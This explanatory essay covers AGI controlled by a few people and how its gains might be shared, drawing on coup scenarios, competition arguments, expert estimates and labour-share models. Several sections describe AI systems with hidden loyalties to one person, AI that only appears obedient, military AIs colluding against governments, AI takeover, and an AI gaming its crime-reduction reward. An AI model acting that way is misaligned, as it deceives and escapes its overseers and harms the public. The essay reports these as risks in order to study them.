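# Control of AGI by a few people and how its benefits would be shared

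## What it means for a few people to control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as they do. Anyone who directed such AI would have an unpaid workforce that might never refuse an order. If only a few people directed it, they could hold most of the world's income and political power, and everyone else's share might depend on what those few wanted. Philosophers and AI researchers have written about versions of this possibility since the early 2000s.

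Control of AGI by a few people would be a large departure from the present, even though power and wealth are already unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and more than 800 million live on less than $3 a day. But no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's output, and no company accounts for as much as 1 per cent.

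### The main terms

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and far exceeds the best humans at virtually every task. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes early superintelligent machines building better ones. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. If it happened inside one project, that project could leave its rivals far behind.

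A controller is a person or small group whose instructions the most advanced AI follows, such as a head of state or the chief executive of a company. Control in this sense requires intent alignment, which means that the AI does what its controller intends, whether or not that is good for others. Nobody can yet guarantee intent alignment. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that developers train an AI by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on some objective, and many different goals would produce the same high score. They imagine a law-enforcement AI that is rewarded in training for a fall in reported crime and could learn to suppress complaints. An AI that went wrong in this way on a large scale would have no controller, and the generosity of its owners would hardly matter. Who gives the instructions therefore matters more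 as alignment improves.

A population has leverage over its rulers because it can withhold work, taxes, military service and votes. Big undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that autocrats today need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to their cruelty. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

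Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that has become impossible or very difficult to change. Many arrangements that looked permanent ended when somebody died. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) observes that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at weak moments such as the death of a dictator. AI could continue a dead dictator's policies, depriving opponents of that opportunity.

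### Two claims that can come apart

The worry about concentrated control of AGI is that very few people could come to direct it, and that the distribution of its benefits would then depend on those people's motives.

A few people could control AGI without everyone else depending on their generosity for a share of the benefits. A population that kept its votes, courts and tax system could take part of the gains whether or not the controllers were generous. The controllers' motives would decide how the gains were shared only if people had also lost most of their leverage, or if the law could no longer be enforced against the controllers.

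Ownership and control of AGI are also different things, and they could be far apart at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. A shareholder proposal in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at more than 61 per cent and his economic interest at 14 per cent. The two differ because one class of shares carries extra votes. If Meta built AGI under this structure, Zuckerberg could outvote all the other shareholders together, although they would hold 86 per cent of the economic interest. Their interest would be worth having only while somebody could enforce their rights against him. According to the proposal's sponsor, a pension fund, 88 per cent of outside shareholders backed equal voting rights in 2025. The board opposes the change, arguing that the present structure lets management think long term.

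In the opposite case, many people control the AI but few own it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, mention a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. Millions of users would direct the AI to their own ends, while the money went to a few owners. Voting reform of the kind Meta's shareholders want would do little to spread that benefit, and taxes or wider shareholding would do more.

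### How money and political power produce each other

Economic inequality concerns who receives income and owns wealth, while political inequality concerns whose decisions prevail. A society can have much of one and less of the other, but AGI could make each do more to increase the other.

AI could concentrate political power by changing how people earn income. Today people earn income either from work (the labour share of total income) or from assets (the capital share), and Bostrom and colleagues note that wages are spread more evenly than income from assets. AI that replaced workers would move income towards the owners of assets. Clarke and Whittlestone consider the extreme case, in which the labour share falls to almost nothing and people can no longer trade work for income. The minority who owned the capital and the AI systems would then control the future without anyone having staged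 a coup.

Great wealth buys influence directly, and it could also bring influence through the taxes that wealthy companies pay. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work harder, pay more tax and rebel less. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied the vast majority of tax revenue. Elections might continue, but the government would need much less from its voters.

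Political power can also come before wealth. Bostrom and colleagues describe a regime that no longer needs the support of the public or the wider elite because it has automated security and surveillance systems. Its members could then take a larger share of national output, even if none of them was rich or owned an AI company at the start.

These are mechanisms rather than forecasts. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, but they expressly decline to call concentration likely.

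### When concentration counts as extreme

Since some concentration of power exists everywhere, the term needs a threshold. Stead and Hobbs begin with power itself, which they define, after the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration becomes extreme on their account when three conditions hold together:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
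2. That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor might acquire the power through sole access to the best AI, through control of the hardware it runs on, or by adding AI to something the actor already has, such as a secret police. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration does not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, because the companies have not used their position to disempower most people. An AI monopoly that a parliament could still break up would not meet it either.

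Entrenchment is the most demanding condition, and Stead and Hobbs approach it by asking what has removed rulers in the past. Generals and senior officials could turn on a head of state, and boards and executives could turn on the head of a company. The public could refuse to work. Stronger rivals appeared from outside, and leaders died or societies changed their minds. Loyal AI could replace the officials and workers, a growing lead in AI could shut out rivals, and values built into AI systems could outlast the people who chose them.

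The definition is based on power, so it could apply even to a population that is well off. If a controller paid everyone a generous income but gave nobody a say, the majority would be politically disempowered, and the arrangement would count as extreme if no one could reverse it. Whether the controller would actually pay that income is a separate question that depends partly on the controller's motives.

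### Five kinds of motive

An altruistic controller wants other people to do well for their own sake and sees AGI as a way to help them. A mainly selfish controller who cares somewhat about others would give up something, perhaps very little, to help them. A status-seeking controller wants to stand above other people, so their gains can feel like a loss. An ideological controller wants the world to fit a doctrine and shares with others as far as the doctrine allows. A malevolent controller values other people's suffering or subjection for its own sake.

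Real people mix these motives, but the distinctions still matter, and they might matter more as the world grew richer. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if a tiny fraction of output could give everyone an excellent life, it would matter enormously whether a controller cared slightly about other people or not at all.

The darker kinds have real examples. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. They also quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who holds that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. His view of what the future should contain is sincere, and it guarantees humans no share. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that around 3 per cent of the population are sociopaths or psychopaths, but the few people who could gain control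 of AGI are not a random sample of that population.

### Where the idea came from

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart.

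Bostrom argued that a singleton could either increase inequality or reduce it. A state, an elite group or one individual with a decisive technological lead might appropriate enormous resources and so become a singleton. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly. But if a singleton went bad, everything would go bad with it. When a single state fails today, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and better-run countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might keep it stable for ever. He also thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form.

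Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed a "common good principle". As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* gives it, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The case for agreeing on this early is that nobody yet knows who will build it first. In a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, one contributor tied this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair outcome is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which restate the principle and add that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 28* objected that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence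 existed, but a party that had gained the lead would be unlikely to share, least of all with its competitors. The principle has no enforcement behind it, so a developer in the lead could abandon it.

In a 2022 review of the literature on AI risk, Clarke and Whittlestone described a particularly extreme scenario in which a small group uses AI to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time. The group might gain power suddenly, as the Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas, or gradually, through the spread of the leading AI developers' values. Clarke and Whittlestone struggled to find any work on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way.

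A year later Hendrycks and colleagues listed concentration of power among the catastrophic risks and noted that governments afraid of terrorists using AI might keep the technology in the hands of a trusted minority, which could itself become the danger. *Distribution*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, includes a review question on the same trade-off, in which wide access invites misuse by the public and tight control invites misuse by the people who hold it. By 2026 people who might themselves control AGI had voiced the concern too. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that was happening "almost by accident".

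As of December 2026, no AI can do nearly all human work, but the best models do far more of it than they did a year ago. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

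## How a small group could gain control: scenarios and expert estimates

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, but AI that did their work would let a ruler manage without them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the consequences in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

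To stage a coup today, plotters must persuade some soldiers to join them and the rest to stand aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to lose. If robots and drones replaced soldiers, plotters would not need to persuade anyone. The machines would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar attributes this partly to control of information, since the rest of the army gives up once it believes the plotters have won.

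The same machines would help the new ruler stay in power. The ruler could discard even the allies who had helped with the coup, and Forethought expects this to make the regime unusually stable. In a related argument about the American presidency, Rozenshtein (2025) contends in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations.

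These scenarios assume AI far more capable than today's, which cannot yet replace a ruler's whole staff. Forethought describes systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can both do desk work and control robots. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. The robots are less certain. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but building robots that match people at every physical task still requires significant technical progress.

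### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely: AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Military AI could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey presidential orders. Forethought imagines a country that buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush they do not settle which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots would then obey illegal orders, including ones that made a coup possible.

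It is hard to write a better rule. To prevent a coup, military AI would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and the AI may not know enough to judge. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. Commanders may be reluctant to let a machine decide those questions, especially since it could refuse a lawful order by mistake.

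An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be most likely to benefit, and that the danger would be greatest if governments and armed forces came to depend on the company's systems. In April 2025 it judged that nobody could easily give a prominent AI system such a loyalty without being noticed. It expects this to become easier as AI improves, although detection methods will improve too. Outside auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did.

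A few people could gain exclusive access to advanced AI if the number of AI projects shrank or if a project restricted access internally. Rising costs could drive some developers out, and a government worried about terrorists or foreign rivals could merge the others into a single national project. Inside a project, safety is a reason to let only a few people use the most dangerous capabilities, and a chief executive or senior official might claim an exemption from the restrictions. Once AI did the research, most human researchers would no longer need access. An executive with exclusive access would not have to wait for the army to adopt AI, because superhuman AI could design new weapons or break into the state's existing automated weapons.

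Each development could make the others more likely, as Forethought illustrates with a story set in 2030. The US government puts all frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He does not start out wanting to be a dictator, but is later moved by a fear many people would share, that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. The armed forces adopt the project's systems, which by then are secretly loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

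A coup in one country could also affect the rest of the world. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a summary of their report, suggests that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize the country with the most advanced AI. If rapid progress had given that country a large lead over the others, its new ruler would inherit that lead.

Armed forces are slow to buy new technology, which is an objection to scenarios that depend on automated armies. Hadshar accepted this when her interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised it, but she was not reassured. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war, and an army that had been slow to adopt AI might have little experience of vetting it when a crisis forced it to speed up. Slow procurement would delay a coup that relied on the state's own robots, but it would do much less to hinder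 a company that kept its best AI to itself.

Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them started now. It wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, to have their models audited for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. It wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. It still expects them to help, partly because leaders might only think of seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity.

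### How a lead of months could become decisive

The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another in capability for the past couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of that size could matter far more during an intelligence explosion, because progress would be so fast that a rival three months behind would be far less capable.

Suppose a single number could measure capability. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead and capability doubling once a year, the ratio is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, so the leader is about 19 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a ratio of 2^3, so the leader is eight times as capable.

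| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The gap between two companies could grow quickly. For example, the capability of a company's AI might double every year until the AI is good enough to take over the company's research, and every month after that. If the leader reaches this point three months before the follower, its AI is only 19 per cent more capable at that moment. By the time the follower gets there, the leader's AI has doubled in capability three times and is eight times as capable as the follower's. The ratio then stays the same, because both companies are doubling every month.

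These figures only illustrate the argument. Nobody knows how fast capability would double, or how much an eightfold advantage would help against an army. The calculation also assumes the lead stays at three months. A follower might shorten it by copying the leader's methods, while the leader might lengthen it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them. Forethought considers all of these possible. Cotra acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on the speed of the intelligence explosion.

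In Cotra's account, the danger comes from needing AI to defend against AI. Software developers already have to use AI to find and repair security flaws that other AI could exploit, and she expects auditors, police and armies to need it for defence too. If one company's AI were far ahead of the rest, nothing else could protect the public from it. The government might buy that AI and become wholly dependent on a supplier whose systems were loyal to its chief executive. Or the company might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

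Cotra proposes two remedies:

1. Companies would have to offer for sale any model that they use internally.
2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

Both need an outside party to check that companies comply. She also considered keeping several companies at the same level, but a closer race leaves each company less time for safety work, and such a balance would be difficult to engineer.

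Her first remedy has a serious drawback, because the models that would give a company the most power over everyone else would also be the most dangerous to sell openly. Forethought expects companies to withhold superhuman hacking and weapons design from the public for this reason, and its proposal to share these capabilities with a few independent bodies seems easier to defend. Selling a model would not equalise power either, since a buyer who can afford to run a thousand copies would have much less power than a company that runs a million. The second remedy does not require selling dangerous models, but it is difficult to say what the law requires in a crisis.

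One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch would then decide which goals the leading AI was trained to pursue. This would prevent a company from holding too much power, but it would give the same power to a head of government.

### Elections that stop mattering

A small group might also gain control without a coup. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States in which people still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI run by big technology companies. The AI favours candidates who approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over state handouts, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment,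 and influence what everyone else believes.

Wealth would be a major source of power in this scenario. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Money would turn into labour much faster, which Hadshar expects to strengthen the existing tendency of wealth to produce power. She also mentions more speculative versions, in which one company or country grows so fast that it accounts for 99 per cent of the world's production, or in which whoever first claims the resources of space keeps them indefinitely.

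Hadshar worries most that people might not see this coming, since they would presumably try to stop it if they did. Technology could change too fast for the public to follow, and powerful people could add to the confusion on purpose. Both she and Davidson take coups seriously, but she puts more weight than he does on wealth and on the public's ability to understand events. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could lose its influence without anyone seeking power.

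Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that citizens would give up political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but worried that it might no longer affect the decisions that mattered. Qureshi also asked why governments would not simply redistribute the new wealth. Hadshar expects some redistribution, at least within rich countries. But people who live on handouts cannot strike, so they have less protection than workers if the government later changes its mind.

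This scenario is harder to test than a coup. Robots surrounding the White House would be obvious, but people could argue for decades about whether elections still mattered, and companies already have some influence over candidates and policy. The scenario also requires the oligarchs to want roughly the same things. If rival companies backed rival candidates, voters would keep some real choice. Hadshar allows for a milder outcome in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds power. The world has seen oligarchy on that scale before. The size of the ruling group would depend partly on how many companies can build the best AI.

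### Whether competition would prevent it

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that the technology itself pushes the AI industry towards concentration. Narechania had earlier argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit because a model is expensive to train and cheap to use, so a second company that trains its own model duplicates the largest expense. A popular model also brings in more user data, which could improve it and attract still more users.

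In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both arguments. They accept that training a leading model is expensive, but say the cost has to be compared with the size of the market. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion of revenue, so the market has room for several companies.

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that it is cheap to stay slightly behind the best models. Developers of openly available models regularly match what the best model could do about six months earlier. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein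 and Salib agree, but point out that the research is now done and anyone can produce a model of that standard for about $5 million.

Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue for two reasons. First, they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later. Second, capability rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends a small fraction of the leader's budget can still come fairly close to the leader's capability. They compare the leader to a nineteenth-century railway company, which would not have kept its monopoly for long if its competitors' price for laying track had halved every eight months.

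They argue that having many users gives a company much less of a data advantage than it did before late 2024. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises on hard problems in a virtual environment and learns from its correct answers. The quality of those environments depends more on a company's engineers than on its customers. Newcomers have also succeeded before. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

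This is a good argument against a lasting monopoly in the sale of AI models, but a weaker one against a seizure of power, because a company could seize power during a short lead. A leader six months ahead would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. A government facing a hostile model might not have six months to wait, as customers looking for a cheaper model do. The competition Goldstein and Salib describe also requires the leader to sell its best models, which Cotra fears it might not do.

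Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips, cloud computing and electricity, where a bottleneck could limit the number of competitors regardless of the price of training. They also describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power, earn very thin profit margins and reduce wealth inequality, but are still immensely powerful. Market competition also could not stop a government from taking over the companies.

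### AI that nobody controls

A more basic objection is that nobody would end up in control. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. On this view, a chief executive who used such a system to seize power would not keep it. Some other researchers think the danger is near. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover within one year and close to 50 per cent within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (November 2026).

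Forethought replies that misaligned AI would not rule out a coup. A would-be ruler might use systems that only appeared obedient, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took power. Cotra describes an arms race that ends similarly, with the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperating against both governments.

Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some people reject the distinction between a human takeover and an AI takeover. They say that most scenarios would involve both people and AI seeking power, and that most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The second argument assumes that a human controller would do little good, but that depends on the controller's motives. The distinction matters a great deal for how the benefits of AGI would be shared, because a misaligned AI might leave no people alive to benefit.

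The objection lowers the overall chance that a small group of humans ends up in charge, but not the chance of human control if alignment succeeds. Readers of an estimate therefore need to know whether it applies only if alignment succeeds.

### What the estimates say

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance to both assumptions being true would put the chance that they are true and lead to this outcome at 0.6 × 0.23, or about 14 per cent.

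| Route to control | What happens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Led by an autocracy | The autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| Led by a democratic head of government | The head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest routes |
| Led by the head of an AI company | The company gets past its own government | About 8% for all such routes together |
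| All routes | Fewer than 25 people control the future | About 23% |

More than half of the risk that a small group gains control involves a head of government. Company heads acting without a head of government account for only about a third, because a government can see that a company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government who wants the same power already has an army, a police force and legal authority over the companies.

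nonplus is frank about the method. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model are themselves gut estimates of smaller steps. The ranges around them are wide. Breaking a large question into small ones makes the reasoning easier to check, and a reader who disagrees about one step can change it and see what happens to the total. It does not add any evidence about the steps themselves. The limit of 25 people also matters, since a ruling party committee of 100 with total control would not count.

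*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

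Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, 0.02 points behind the three risks that tied for first. The experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8 per cent.

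These results cover a much broader risk than control by a few people. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. An AI cartel that cost its customers $100 billion would qualify even if every government in the world stayed in place. The experts also gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, so the 18 per cent estimate for this one is not very exceptional.

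The margin of error around the 18 per cent, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could lie outside it. Experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and power centralisation was among the risks they disagreed on more, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate. People already worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

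The survey's 18 per cent and nonplus's 23 per cent describe different events over different periods, and only one is conditional on superintelligence arriving and alignment succeeding, so neither figure confirms the other. The survey does show that a large group of people who work on AI risk rank concentrated power alongside cyberattacks and new weapons, and expect precautions to reduce the danger without removing it. The estimate by nonplus is more useful for comparing the routes, because one person judged all of them on the same assumptions.

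That comparison depends on how fast AI progresses. The figure nonplus gives for company heads is low because governments can notice a dangerous company and stop it, but Cotra describes an intelligence explosion in which a government might be unable to do either without the company's own AI. Anyone who expects capability to double every month for a while has reason to put the figure well above 8 per cent. If progress is slower and governments watch the companies closely, the greater danger is that a head of government will take control of the AI those companies build.

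## Economic models: who earns the income when machines do the work

Whether a head of government or a company controls the most advanced AI, somebody will own it and receive its income. The size of that income depends largely on how much employers still have to pay people for their work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes two ways AI could increase inequality. First, innovators earn a surplus, which can far exceed their research costs if competitors cannot easily follow them. Second, inventions change what everyone else earns, for example by lowering radiologists' wages. The surplus enriches the owners of particular companies, while lower wages enrich owners of capital in general. For a few people to receive most of the world's income, both would probably have to happen on a huge scale.

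### What decides the labour share

The US labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the capital share has recently risen as high as 44 per cent in American businesses outside farming.

These figures are not yet evidence that AI is taking workers' income, because the labour share was falling long before AI could do much office work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and from companies' higher mark-ups. It also reports mixed evidence on whether AI is displacing workers across the whole economy. Average wages can rise while the labour share falls, if total income grows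 fast enough.

Economists explain the labour share partly by how easily firms can replace people with machines. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

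Suppose that owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income, and that the amount of capital per worker then doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls by 75 per cent relative to wages. This outweighs the doubling of capital, so the capital share drops from 40 to 25 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the relative return falls by only 29 per cent, and the capital share rises to about 49 per cent. In general, more capital per worker lowers the capital share when the elasticity is below 1 and raises it when the elasticity is above 1.

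In the past, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has probably been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Extra tools are of little use without more people to use them. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about history when he argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their view, as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But robots and AI that could work without people would remove the need for more workers, and the elasticity could then rise well above 1.

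### Why wages may rise before they fall

Korinek and Stiglitz model AI as machine labour that does exactly the same work as human labour. Output is F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. An extra unit of machine labour adds its own output, but it also makes capital scarcer relative to labour, so wages fall and the return on capital rises. The existing owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. If investors then build enough capital to match the extra labour, wages can return to their old level, but human workers' share of the much larger economy keeps shrinking.

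*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines take over more work. It divides work into tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. When machines take over a task, the economy produces more, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The productivity gain has the larger effect on wages at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it.

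The simulations start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and labour receiving 66 per cent of income. If machines advance to 82 per cent of tasks while the amount of capital stays fixed, output rises by about 31 per cent, but wages fall by 64 per cent and labour's share of income drops to 18 per cent. Nearly a fifth of tasks still require people at that point, but there are too many workers for them, and any further displaced workers must compete directly with machines.

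In practice people would save and invest, and the new capital would push wages up again. Whether wages keep rising depends on how fast people invest compared with how fast work is automated. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, and if some difficult tasks always remain to be automated, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
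|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise steadily, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks go |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

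The percentages and dates depend on assumed values, but the cause of the recovery in the last scenario does not. As long as some necessary work still requires people, enough investment can make workers scarce again. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly concludes that inequality rises and then falls back if people keep some essential tasks, but necessarily increases once human thinking is no longer essential to production.

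### Higher pay and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live performance is probably supplementary. In his model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

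After that, no wage can exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. A firm that can replace an accountant with $20 of computing an hour will not pay the accountant $25. Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, total wages stop keeping pace with the economy and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this limit is a long way off. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. By this measure, the highest possible labour share would fall to a half only when computers matched the combined capacity of all human brains. That would happen sooner if AI could do a person's work with less computing power than a brain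 uses.

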